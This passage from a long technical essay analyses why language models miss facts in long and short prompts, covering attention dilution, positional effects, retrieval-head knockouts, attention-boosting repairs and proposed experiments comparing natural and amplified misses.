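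Varying the needle's depth can't explain every retrieval failure. If a model misreads a short lease with a single deposit, it can't have confused that deposit with a neighboring one. Moving the deposit clause around would not produce that kind of miss, and misses from the middle of a 20-item list would do little to explain why the model misread the lease.

### How position makes filler more harmful

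Whatever lowers the needle's score at a bad position, dilution then determines how much the loss matters. If a bad position lowers the needle's score by d, the mass on a needle with a margin of m among N filler tokens becomes

1 / (1 + N × exp(d) × exp(−m))

A loss of d has exactly the same effect as multiplying the amount of filler by exp(d), so a loss of 2 is equivalent to about 7.4 times as much filler. For a needle with a margin of 8, a loss of 2 reduces the number of filler tokens needed to take half the weight from 2,980 to about 400.

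Moving the needle can therefore raise the miss rate without adding text. In the two earlier examples, the model misses when the needle has less than half the weight, and it misses on one prompt in 10,000 with 1,000 filler tokens. The table shows the miss rate in each example if the researcher keeps the 1,000 tokens and moves the needle to a worse position.

| Loss of score from position | Mean margin 10.6, standard deviation 1 | Mean margin 14.3, standard deviation 2 |
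|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

If moving the needle reduces every prompt's margin by the same amount, the additional misses come from the prompts with the smallest margins, which would also miss first if the researcher added filler. The researcher could then collect the same misses by changing either depth or length, and changing depth would take much less compute.

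The effects of length and position are harder to separate when the positional loss grows with length, as it does in Wu and colleagues' analysis of RoPE. If a researcher lengthens the prompt and keeps the needle at 10% depth, the prompt contains more filler and the needle is farther from the question, so either change could cause the extra misses. Adding all the extra filler before the needle would keep its distance from the question constant.

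With drift, changing the needle's depth is no longer equivalent to changing the context length. If the positional term raises a filler token's score above the needle's, the head can fail even when the prompt contains little filler. Attention weights can help distinguish drift from the combined effect of position and dilution. When position and dilution combine, the needle should still have the highest score, and the weight it loses should be spread over many tokens. In drift, a few wrong tokens should have most of the weight.

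A competitor can make position matter even in a very short prompt. Suppose there are only 100 filler tokens, the needle scores 8 higher than each of them, and a competitor scores 2 lower than the needle. The needle then gets about 0.86 of the attention weight. If moving the needle lowers its score by 2 and the competitor's score stays the same, the two tie and the needle's share falls to about 0.44. Without the competitor, the needle would still have about 0.80 after the move, enough for a head that needs half the weight on the needle to retrieve it.

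## Does changing the attention on the needle change the outcome?

In some tests, low attention on the needle correlates with wrong answers, but this doesn't show that low attention causes them. If an early layer encodes the question incorrectly, for example, that error could cause both the low attention and the wrong answer.

Researchers test for causation by changing the attention on the needle and checking whether the answer changes. Some switch off attention heads on prompts that the model normally answers correctly. Others try to correct wrong answers by increasing the attention on the needle, which tests more directly why misses happen.

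### Switching off retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues (2024) masked attention heads in order of retrieval score, starting with the highest. For comparison, they masked the same number of random heads. With the top 50 heads masked (about 5% of the total), every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads lowered scores much less.

The type of error depended on how many heads were masked. With only a few masked, the model gave incomplete answers that, for example, mentioned the sandwich but not the park. As more heads were masked, it increasingly made up its answers, for example by recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

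Bayram ran a stricter version in June 2026, using the passphrase test on prompts of about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Setting the output of 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, while zeroing 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy only to 58%, and zeroing random heads again had no effect.

The result in Qwen may have been partial because other heads took over the copying. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the heads that copy from the needle change from one token to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 different heads did so at some point.

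Lin and colleagues ran each step twice, first to see which heads were copying and then with those heads masked. This lowered accuracy more than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list. When they masked five or more active heads, about five to seven of the model's 20 highest-ranked heads started copying in their place. Even so, accuracy fell to zero once they had masked 20. A mild effect from masking a fixed list therefore doesn't show that retrieval heads are unimportant.

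Retrieval heads also matter when the model has to do more than copy. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested them on a counting task. Masking 32 retrieval heads in a Qwen model turned 67.5% of its correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 8.8% for random heads. In a Gemma model, masking six retrieval heads did the same to 33.3% of correct answers, compared with 12.5% for random heads.

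A more targeted test disrupts attention at one position and leaves the heads working elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues ran this test on the small models they had trained to recall lists. Recall fell for the item at that position and its immediate neighbors. Disrupting attention to the first token, the attention sink, lowered recall across the whole list. Attention to the sink therefore has some use, and moving it to the needle could do harm.

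### Removing part of the match between query and key

Bayram also weakened retrieval heads without switching them off. In most models in this study, each head's query and key have 128 entries, which RoPE rotates in pairs. In OLMo 2, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 2.6 million. Bayram set some of these entries to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads and tested the model on 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens.

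| Entries set to zero, out of 128 | Accuracy, slowest entries | Accuracy, random entries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest entries had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. OLMo 2 remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text, but Qwen2.5 7B got noticeably worse at it, so in that model the damage went beyond retrieval.

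Bayram concludes that the slow entries carry the information about distant positions that a lookup needs. They may also carry much of the match in content. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair in OLMo 2 turns by less than one degree, so its contribution to the score hardly depends on where the needle is. Repeating the test with the needle next to the question would help separate the two explanations, because losing long-range position information should do little harm there.

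The same study shows how easily an experiment of this kind can miss a real effect. Changing one head at a time did nothing, because the others were enough for a correct answer. Changing 30 heads was also too few in some models:

| Model | Share of retrieval heads changed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50% | 58.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 97.5 points |
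| Mistral 7B | 31% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 22.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 69 points |

A researcher who stopped at 30 heads in Mistral would have concluded that the slow entries don't matter. Similarly, if a researcher tries to repair a miss by boosting attention in only a few heads and the answer stays wrong, lack of attention may still have caused the miss.

### Why breaking retrieval doesn't explain misses

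The knockouts show that a model needs its retrieval heads to answer correctly, but when those heads are intact, its wrong answers could still have another cause.

Suppose a model reads a lease and gives the deposit as 4,510 euros instead of 4,150. The retrieval heads may have attended to the wrong number, or they may have attended to the right one and a later layer swapped two digits. In either case, switching off the heads would ruin the answer to almost any question about the lease.

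Masking heads can be seen as an extreme form of stress. If a model misses one ordinary prompt in 10,000 and masking makes it miss every prompt, the amplification factor is 10,000. But the researcher chose the cause of the misses under masking, so they provide no evidence about what caused the original miss.

### Boosting attention without retraining

In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the attention on relevant text while a model was writing its answer. They first studied a task in which the prompt lists the links in a network and the model has to follow a path, looking up the one correct link at each step. As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%.

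At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%, but their attention mass on it fell sharply. Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads find the link and dilution weakens the signal. The top 5% is a loose standard, though, because in a list of 1,000 links, the correct one would still count as found with 49 wrong ones ranked above it.

Their method runs in three stages for each new token:

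1. It averages the attention weights of the retrieval heads to estimate how relevant each earlier token is.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for at least 95% or 97.5% of that average attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds the same amount, ln β, to the selected tokens' scores in every head, then runs the model again to choose the next token.

Adding ln β to a selected token's attention score multiplies its weight relative to the unselected text by β. A needle with a margin of 8 among 32,000 filler tokens has about 0.09 of the weight. If the method selects only the needle and β is 4, the needle's weight rises to about 0.27. If the method also selects a competitor, both get the same boost, so their ratio within a head doesn't change. The method should therefore help more against dilution by filler than against a competitor with a higher score.

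With 128,000-token prompts, the method improved Qwen3-8B's scores on MRCR and LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, by up to 25% in relative terms compared with YaRN alone. The intervention directly changes only attention weights, but it changes them in all heads, including those that play no part in the lookup, so some of the gain may come from better use of the text after retrieval.

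### Retraining the queries on the prompt

Bansal and colleagues raised attention by briefly training the model on the prompt it was about to answer. The model reads the prompt once and stores the keys and values, which then stay fixed. Training makes 32 small updates to the matrices that produce queries, each based on next-token prediction over a random stretch of 128 tokens of the prompt.

The comparison group used about the same amount of computation to write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on finding a bug in code. Attention mass is the average over all heads and layers.

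| Prompt length | Mass, reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Mass, query training | Accuracy, query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.64 | 50.0% | 0.58 | 45.7% |
| 2,050 tokens | 0.38 | 21.6% | 0.51 | 41.6% |
| 7,450 tokens | 0.26 | 17.2% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.12 | 10.0% | 0.35 | 20.2% |

Across the eight results, higher attention mass always goes with higher accuracy, regardless of the method. For example, query training at 10,000 tokens and reasoning at 2,050 tokens have similar masses and similar accuracies. The same ordering holds for the transaction-log task.

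But attention mass doesn't fully determine accuracy. In the transaction task, query training kept the average mass almost constant (0.42 at 512 tokens and 0.41 at 2,536), yet accuracy fell by nearly half, from 28.0% to 14.4%. Longer logs evidently made the task harder in some way that the average mass doesn't capture.

It is also unclear whether the extra attention on the needle caused the gains. Bansal and colleagues prove that an update can raise the needle's margin, but the proof assumes the training objective is to increase attention on the needle. The actual objective was to predict random stretches of the prompt, and the method was not given the needle's position. Changing the queries changes how every head attends to all the text, so the model may also have adapted to the style of the code. Training the queries on similar code from a different prompt would be a useful control.

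On existing tests, the gains varied by task. Qwen3-4B scored 43.6% on questions about long dialogues with query training, compared with 30.8% with reasoning. On structured data, it scored 35.3% with either method.

### Restoring retrieval among 10,000 documents

Gollapudi and colleagues tested several changes to attention in their small document-retrieval model, whose accuracy fell to nearly zero with 10,000 documents. One version multiplied the attention scores by a learned factor and the logarithm of the number of documents, which makes attention sharper in larger collections. The table compares this version with the original model on web search questions. The attention masses in the table are typical values for six retrieval heads in one layer.

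| Documents | Mass, original | Accuracy, original | Mass, scaled | Accuracy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 95.8% | 0.92 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 75.2% | 0.63 | 74.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 43.8% | 0.14 | 49.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.02 | about 17% |

The extra attention helped only in the larger collections. With 1,000 documents, attention on the right document rose by about a third, but accuracy didn't improve. A standard search model also scored 75.2% at that size, so many of the remaining errors may come from documents that are hard to tell apart, however much attention the right one gets.

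The scaled version was trained separately, so its other weights also differ from the original's. A version trained with an adjustable sink provides a partial control. It also learned to adapt to the number of documents, but its attention mass stayed close to the original's, and its accuracy was only 2.5% with 10,000 documents. Retraining with information about the collection's size was therefore not enough to restore accuracy.

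A third approach used the original model without retraining it. Partway through its layers, the model dropped all but the 256 documents with the highest attention scores. This raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the search model's 20.2%. Changes from retraining can't explain the gain, because the weights were the same.

The shortlist reduces dilution by removing filler, but it also removes competitors that outscore the right document in later layers. In addition, it returns those layers to conditions like those in training, when the model had 256 documents in its context.

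Measurements by Gollapudi and colleagues suggest that dilution directly accounts for only part of the loss, although they call it the primary bottleneck at this scale. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the odds of attention landing on the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800. The 20-fold growth would by itself reduce the odds by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others.

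That fall probably comes from the query. The model processes each document separately, so a document's keys barely change when the collection grows. But the query has passed through earlier layers that attend to the whole collection, where either diluted attention or attention to the wrong documents could have damaged it.

### Giving irrelevant text no weight at all

Sparse attention can exclude low-scoring tokens completely. In one version, called sparsemax, the head subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. It uses the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

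Adding 1,000 more tokens with a score of 0 leaves those weights unchanged. Under softmax, the same addition cuts the top token's weight from 0.57 to less than 0.01.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* used a related function that also adjusts to the length of the prompt. A small model trained on sequences of 64 tokens retrieved the value paired with a key 95.3% of the time in sequences of 65,000 tokens. It did better than models with softmax or scaled softmax.

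This shows that a transformer can learn a lookup that still works after a thousandfold increase in length. It is weaker evidence about misses in existing models, because the researchers trained their models with the new function from the start. Sparse attention also changes how the training signal travels through the network, so the models may have learned a different way to do the task. The best results relied on a position scheme other than RoPE, although the researchers gave the competing methods that scheme too.

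### Locating the needle and still answering wrongly

Some models contain information about where the needle is even when they give the wrong answer. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, called this pattern "know but don't tell." They gave models including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B either 100 pairs of random codes or 30 documents, and asked a question about one pair or document.

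For each layer, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the vector at the last token and predicts which item holds the answer. They tested the probes on lists and documents not used to train them. In the code task, at least one layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model's answer was wrong. In the document task, the best probe was also more accurate than the model at every position.

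When the needle was in the middle of the prompt, its location became readable only in later layers. The later the layer where the location was most readable for a given needle position, the less often the model answered correctly. The model may have too few layers left to turn late information into an answer, but the needle's position could also affect readability and accuracy independently.

These results rule out the explanation that nothing about the needle reaches the end of the prompt, but they don't rule out dilution. If a head puts 0.09 of its attention weight on the needle, its output still contains a weak trace of the needle. A probe trained to detect that trace can amplify it, but the model's later layers may not.

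Lu and colleagues also distinguish between locating an item and being able to use its content. A head could pass on the answer's location, such as pair 57, without passing on the code itself. A researcher could test for this by training a probe to read the first characters of the code.

### Restoring a later state in an audio model

In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair failures in audio models in two ways, by boosting attention and by replacing the model's internal state. They played models a spoken conversation with a background sound, such as rain or a car horn, in the first turn. At the end, they asked a multiple-choice question about the sound or about something the speaker had said.

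As the conversations grew from 2 to 16 turns, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% on the sounds and from 92% to 84% on spoken facts. When the model named the wrong sound in 16-turn conversations, a probe of a late layer still identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Failed answers showed no sign of diluted attention. At 16 turns, the model attended slightly more to the first turn than to the others, and its attention was no more spread out when it failed than when it succeeded. Boosting attention to the first turn in the last layer raised accuracy on failed trials by about 1 point, the same as boosting a random part of the conversation. In a wider search over layers and boost strengths, the best gain was 3.7 points.

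The researchers then replaced the vector at the last position in layer 25 of 28 with one from another conversation. The table shows accuracy on failed trials with 16 turns.

| Source of the new vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 13% |
| Conversation with a different sound | 17% |
| Another failed trial with the same sound | 22% |
| Correctly answered trial with the same sound | 75% |

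Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model holds the information in a form its last layers can't use, and that attention isn't the main problem. The replacement experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. By layer 25 of a successful trial, the answer is probably almost determined, so copying the vector into a failed trial may just insert the right answer. This would work even if the failure came from poor attention in an earlier layer. The comparisons with other vectors show that not just any replacement helps, but they don't rule out this explanation.

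The attention test may also have intervened too late in the model. In long conversations, according to the study's probes, information about the sound reaches the last position mainly in layers 16 to 21. Boosting attention in the last layer can't repair a lookup that failed in those earlier layers. With only 80 failed trials per length, the results are also compatible with a gain of almost 9 points.

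The conclusion about attention applies only weakly to text. Background sounds enter through an audio encoder, and the model often failed to identify them even in the shortest conversations. The spoken facts are more like a needle in text, but the researchers didn't try to repair failures to retrieve them. Their method would work on a text model, ideally with attention boosted in the layers where retrieval happens.

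*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), a partial comparison in text, tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Models did worse when the answer options came before the passage, because the causal mask then stops the options from attending to it. When the passage came first but the researchers blocked the options' attention to it, accuracy fell by 26.8 points.

They also ran the reverse test, inserting the options' vectors from prompts with the passage first into prompts with the options first. This raised accuracy by 6 points, about 40% of the gap between the two orders. Blocked attention caused the original loss, yet replacing later states recovered part of it, so a successful replacement doesn't show that attention was working properly.

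### Which amplified misses are failures to attend?

A miss is a failure to attend if increasing the attention weight on the needle, without changing anything else, would correct it. If the needle already had enough weight, the miss is a failure to use what the model attended to.

The misses among thousands of similar documents are the most likely to be failures to attend to the needle, because narrowing the choice to 256 documents corrected many of them without changing the model's weights. Some errors in long path-following prompts are probably attention failures too, since extra attention improved results on other long tasks. In both cases, the needle may have lost attention to a few strong competitors as well as to a large amount of irrelevant text.

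When retrieval heads attend to the wrong passage, the miss is also a failure to attend to the needle, but sharpening attention could make it worse. Correcting it requires moving attention from that passage to the needle.

In many errors on reasoning tasks, the model seems to find the relevant text but fail to use it. In the shortest bug-finding prompts, Qwen3-4B put 0.64 of its attention on the bug and still got half the answers wrong. The same probably applies when a model can recite a problem from a long prompt but can't solve it, or when GPT-4.1 cites the right record and then gives the wrong answer.

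The code-list misses could belong to either group, because the probes show that the model located the right pair but not how much of its content the model retrieved. A researcher could rerun only the failed prompts with a higher attention score for the needle in all the active retrieval heads, then do the same with an equal boost to another pair. If the needle boost corrected most of the answers and the other boost didn't, the original misses were failures to attend.

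## Do misses in short contexts have the same causes?

No published study appears to trace natural and amplified misses in the same model and compare their causes. Researchers have traced a few kinds of error in short prompts, though, and the best-understood kind resembles the misses that competing text causes in long prompts. These errors aren't strictly natural misses, because the researchers wrote the prompts to produce them. But the prompts contain little filler, so dilution is a less likely cause. Neutral filler of 100 tokens would take half of a head's weight only if the needle's margin were as low as about 4.6, compared with 8 in the earlier examples.

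### Answering with an old value

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a value changes several times and the question asks for the latest one. For example, a user sets a meal preference to gluten-free and later changes it to Mediterranean, but the model answers "gluten-free." The old values are plausible wrong answers, but the question makes clear which value is right.

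They gave Qwen2.5 7B lists of 20, 40 or 80 lines that contained the current value, unrelated text and two, four or eight old values. The model was nearly perfect on lists without old values. With two old values, its accuracy fell from 91% at 20 lines to 70% at 80 lines. With eight, it fell from 51% to 38%. Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values.

This is close to a direct comparison of misses at different lengths. With two old values, making the list four times longer raised the miss rate from 9% to 30%. In all 54 errors across the three lengths, the wrong answer was the more recent of the two old values, so greater length made the same kind of error more common.

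However, dilution in a single head can't explain the increase, because it doesn't change the ratio of the current value's weight to the old values' weights. The extra lines probably changed the scores, either by altering distances or by affecting earlier layers.

Newer models handle simple updates well. On prompts with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times out of 36, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model made no errors.

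### Tracing the error in a small model

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in Pythia-160M, a model with only 144 attention heads. On 648 prompts with four overwrites, the model answered 466 correctly (71.9%), gave an old value on 142 and gave some other wrong answer on 40.

They matched failed prompts with similar prompts that the model got right, then copied the output of individual heads from the successful run into the failed one. They used 43 pairs to rank the heads and another 53 to test the ranking. Replacing the top 12 heads had 81% of the effect of replacing all 144. The table shows averages for the two heads that contributed most. The margin is the current value's attention score minus the highest score among the old values.

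| Head | Measurement | Correct answers | Old-value answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 10 | Margin | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | Attention on the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | Margin | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | Attention on the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |

On failed prompts, an old value typically had a higher attention score than the current one in both heads, so sharpening attention would tend to make these misses worse. The information each head would pass on from the current value was nearly the same in successes and failures, so the misses are failures to attend to the right value.

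In head 10, the old values together received 0.60 of the attention on failed prompts, and the current value received 0.40. These add up to 1, so they seem to cover only attention on the competing values, not how much went to filler. With a margin of −0.26 against a single old value, the current value would receive about 0.44, close to the actual 0.40, so one old value seems to account for most of the competition in this head.

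Removing heads that favored old values corrected 38.4% of 73 errors that were not used to choose the heads. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, though some sets corrected almost 30%.

The opposite experiment found no specific effect. When the researchers removed heads that favored the current value, 4% of 81 correct answers changed to an old value, compared with 3% when they removed random heads. Other heads may have taken over, as Lin and colleagues observed with retrieval heads. A few heads help cause the errors, but the model doesn't seem to rely on an equally small group for its correct answers.

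The error begins before head 2 compares its query with the keys. The researchers replaced the outputs of 12 earlier components that feed into this head's keys with their outputs from successful runs. This restored 75% of the current value's lead over the old one in the model's output, compared with 6% for random components. The researchers could not tell whether the 12 components record the order of the updates.

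Text after the update also matters. In a separate set of 121 failures in short conversations, the model favored the old value in 39 cases when the question came right after the update. In the other 82, it favored the old value only after further turns, which included another mention of that value. Copying the current value's key from a successful run corrected 93% of the failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when it came after the rest of the conversation.

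### A repair that doesn't identify the cause

Guo and colleagues then tried to correct old-value errors in larger models by changing attention at the moment of answering. In selected heads, they raised the scores of the current value and lowered those of the old values by an amount that depended on the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected 395 of 467 errors and preserved all 400 correct answers. Similar changes at random positions had almost no effect on accuracy.

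In Qwen2.5 7B, old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance, yet moving attention corrected most of Llama's errors.

The measurement averages over all heads, so it could miss a difference in a few important ones. Llama's errors may also have had another cause, which a strong enough push toward the right value overrode. Repairing an error therefore doesn't prove that poor attention caused it.

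### Finding what comes before a match

A second kind of short-context error depends on whether the answer comes before or after the words that identify it. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave models strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, then repeated one symbol and asked for the symbol just before or after it. In the string "k 4 t 9 b," for example, 4 comes just before t and 9 just after.

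The tests used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 1,500 strings per length. At every length, all the models were better at finding the next symbol than the previous one. Both tasks used the same strings, so the amount of filler can't explain the difference.

The researchers attribute it to two kinds of attention circuit. Both start with a head that stores information about the preceding token at each position. An *induction head* then looks for a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position, which here is the 9 after t. An *anti-induction head* looks for the earlier t itself and copies the information stored there about the preceding token, the 4. A model trained on ordinary text gets more practice at predicting what comes next, so its induction heads become stronger.

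Removing induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and removing anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on each task strengthened the relevant heads and largely removed the difference between forward and backward copying. When the symbol occurred only once, the model made no errors on strings up to twice as long as those in training. The architecture therefore allows copying in both directions, and the difference comes from training.

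The evidence about circuits is less direct for single lookups because the researchers removed the heads during copying tasks. Fine-tuning also changes the whole model, so its success doesn't prove that weak anti-induction heads caused each miss.

An experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests why the backward lookup is harder. When the answer comes before the word that identifies it, the repeat of that word in the question must first retrieve a pointer to the answer from the word's earlier occurrence. Blocking that step cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, blocking the question word's attention to it left accuracy at 86%.

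Ordinary documents often put the answer before the words that identify it, as in "A deposit of 4,150 euros is due for flat 12." The usual needle, "The secret passphrase is 7KQ2M," puts the answer last. A length sweep that uses only this needle would therefore provide little evidence about misses that depend on a backward lookup, even if it collected many misses.

### Copying errors at a fixed length

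Veitsman and colleagues also tested copying on ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each copied 500 passages from recent research papers, with about 500 tokens per passage and 250,000 in all, without a mistake. If errors are independent, this puts each model's error rate below about one in 80,000 tokens.

The models did make errors on scrambled Latin-style text, in which many words and some sentences repeated. This text was about as long as the research papers, so length can't explain the difference in errors. Almost every error began just after a token that had different continuations elsewhere in the passage, as we would expect if the models copy by matching the preceding text. But many errors would follow such tokens by chance, because they made up about 45% of the distinct tokens and probably a larger share of the positions.

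### Position bias within 10 words

Models also weight some positions more than others in very short text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured this in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B as they predicted the next word.

The researchers used *layer conductance*, which gradually changes the input from blank vectors to the real words and adds up how much the resulting change at each position in a layer affects the predicted word's logit. They moved a 10-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared at every position in the window.

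Each layer's pattern was almost the same across eight texts and a scrambled one. In early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all positions mattered equally. This share grew in later layers, and in the final layer the last word accounted for nearly all the importance. Some early layers also favored the first words. In 50-word windows, the middle mattered noticeably less than the ends.

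The models can still use earlier words despite their growing preference for recent ones. A model computes its prediction from the final vector at the last position, so any useful information from earlier words must reach that position first. The method measures the importance of a position within a layer, and by the later layers the vector at the last position can contain information from the whole window.

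Rahimi and colleagues didn't test fact retrieval or count errors, so their study can't show whether position bias predicts misses. A direct test would place the same fact at each position in 50-word prompts and compare the miss rates with the importance profile. The test would need a weak model or very many prompts, because strong models would rarely miss.

### Comparing short- and long-context misses

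The table compares the update failures with misses from long prompts. The entries come from different models and tasks, so they show only a rough resemblance.

| | Update failures in short prompts | Misses in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | An old value in 331 of 333 errors by Qwen2.5 7B | A decoy value in all six of GPT-4o's errors (Ghaffari and colleagues) |
| Attention on the right item | 0.75 in successes and 0.40 in failures, in one Pythia head | 0.82 among 500 documents and 0.002 among 10,000 (Gollapudi and colleagues) |
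| Margin | Negative in the two main Pythia heads | The right document's score fell relative to the others, cutting its odds about 140-fold |
| Repair | Moving attention to the current value corrected 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors | Keeping only 256 documents raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8% |

In both short and long contexts, the prompt contains text that closely resembles the needle, and attention moves away from the needle. The short-context evidence suggests that a strong distractor causes the miss. With 10,000 documents, the number of distractors also matters, so the causes are only partly the same.

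The resemblance doesn't extend to every short prompt. In Liu's study, attention mass explained little of the variation in loss when there were no rivals, and a lease that states one deposit once may contain none. The errors on backward lookups are also hard to place in either column, because Veitsman and colleagues focused on the circuits and did not report margins.

### Three tests of a shared cause

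To find out whether natural and amplified misses share a cause, researchers need natural misses from a model whose attention they can inspect. About 20 would be enough to detect a large difference. At a miss rate of one in 10,000, collecting that many would take about 200,000 ordinary prompts.

#### Do prompts with small margins fail first?

The researcher would measure the needle's margin in each short prompt, using retrieval heads chosen on other prompts, then add neutral filler in steps until the model answers wrongly. If a head needs to put a fixed share of its attention weight on the needle, each extra unit of margin should multiply the amount of filler needed to cause the first failure by about 2.7. Natural misses should come from the prompts with the smallest margins. If margin were irrelevant, about 2 of 20 natural misses would fall in the tenth of prompts with the lowest margins,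 and the chance of 5 or more would be about 4%.

A small margin could also mean that the prompt is difficult for another reason, such as a confusing question. To control for this, the researcher would compare prompts on which the model gives the right answer a similar lead in its output. Among these prompts, margin should still predict which fail first. The researcher should add the same filler to every prompt, before the needle, so that the needle's distance from the question stays constant. The researcher should also remeasure the margin after each step, in case the filler changes it.

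Dilution is less likely to be the shared cause if natural misses have ordinary margins and only the amplified misses come from prompts with small margins, or if adding filler corrects many natural misses. Some natural misses would disappear after any change to the prompt, so the researcher needs to know how many disappear after a harmless rewording of the existing filler. If dilution caused the natural misses, adding thousands of tokens should correct far fewer of them than the rewording does.

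We could make a first attempt with Liu's published measurements, because each trial has a matching short prompt and attention mass could serve as a proxy for margin. OLMo 2 would be the most informative model, because the others hardly ever missed with neutral filler. We could use these data to learn which prompts fail first under stress, but not whether ordinary misses follow the same order.

#### Does a repair for amplified misses also fix natural ones?

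The researcher would use amplified misses to find a repair, such as increasing attention to the needle in certain heads, and then test it with the same settings on new amplified misses and on natural misses. Increasing attention to another passage in each prompt by the same amount would show how many answers change just from disturbing the model. Testing the repair on prompts the model already answers correctly would show whether it introduces errors.

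The boost should raise the needle's attention only to the level seen in correct answers to similar prompts. A stronger boost might override an unrelated fault, which is one possible explanation of the Llama result.

A repair can also fail to transfer to short prompts even when the misses have the same cause. For example, scaling attention scores with the logarithm of prompt length may change nothing in a short prompt. It is safer to define the repair by how much attention the needle should receive. Researchers should apply it while the model is answering, because in Pythia a repair applied earlier in the text lost most of its effect once more text followed.

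It would be evidence against a shared cause if the repair corrected most of the new amplified misses but no more natural misses than boosting another passage did. An intermediate result would suggest a mixture of causes. In the earlier example with two causes, a repair for cause B would correct only about 4 of 20 natural misses.

#### Does the miss rate extrapolate to the natural rate?

The third test predicts the miss rate on short prompts from the rates on long ones, then checks the prediction with a direct count. If margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a head needs half its weight on the needle, as in the earlier examples, the miss rate with N filler tokens is

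Φ((ln N − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Miss rates of 5.3% at 8,000 tokens and 41% at 32,000 give μ = 10.6 and σ = 1, which predicts a rate of 0.011% at 1,000 tokens. The table shows what happens if a second cause, unaffected by length, adds 0.04 percentage points at every length.

| Filler tokens | Dilution only | Dilution and a second cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.051% |
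| 2,000 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 8,000 | 5.3% | 5.4% |

The second cause is almost undetectable at 4,000 tokens and above, but it produces nearly four-fifths of the misses at 1,000. Counting the misses in 50,000 short prompts would reveal it, since we would expect about 6 if dilution were the only cause and about 26 with both causes.

The short and long prompts should have the same kinds of needle, question and filler, with the needle at the same distance from the question. The researcher should choose the formula before counting the short-prompt misses, because it is easy to find a curve that fits once the counts are known. Checking the prediction at an intermediate length, such as 2,000 tokens, would help show whether the formula itself is wrong. If the prediction is accurate there but the count at 1,000 tokens is several times higher than predicted, many natural misses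 probably have another cause.

A count that matches the prediction would be weaker evidence, because different causes can produce similar totals. This happened on one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks.
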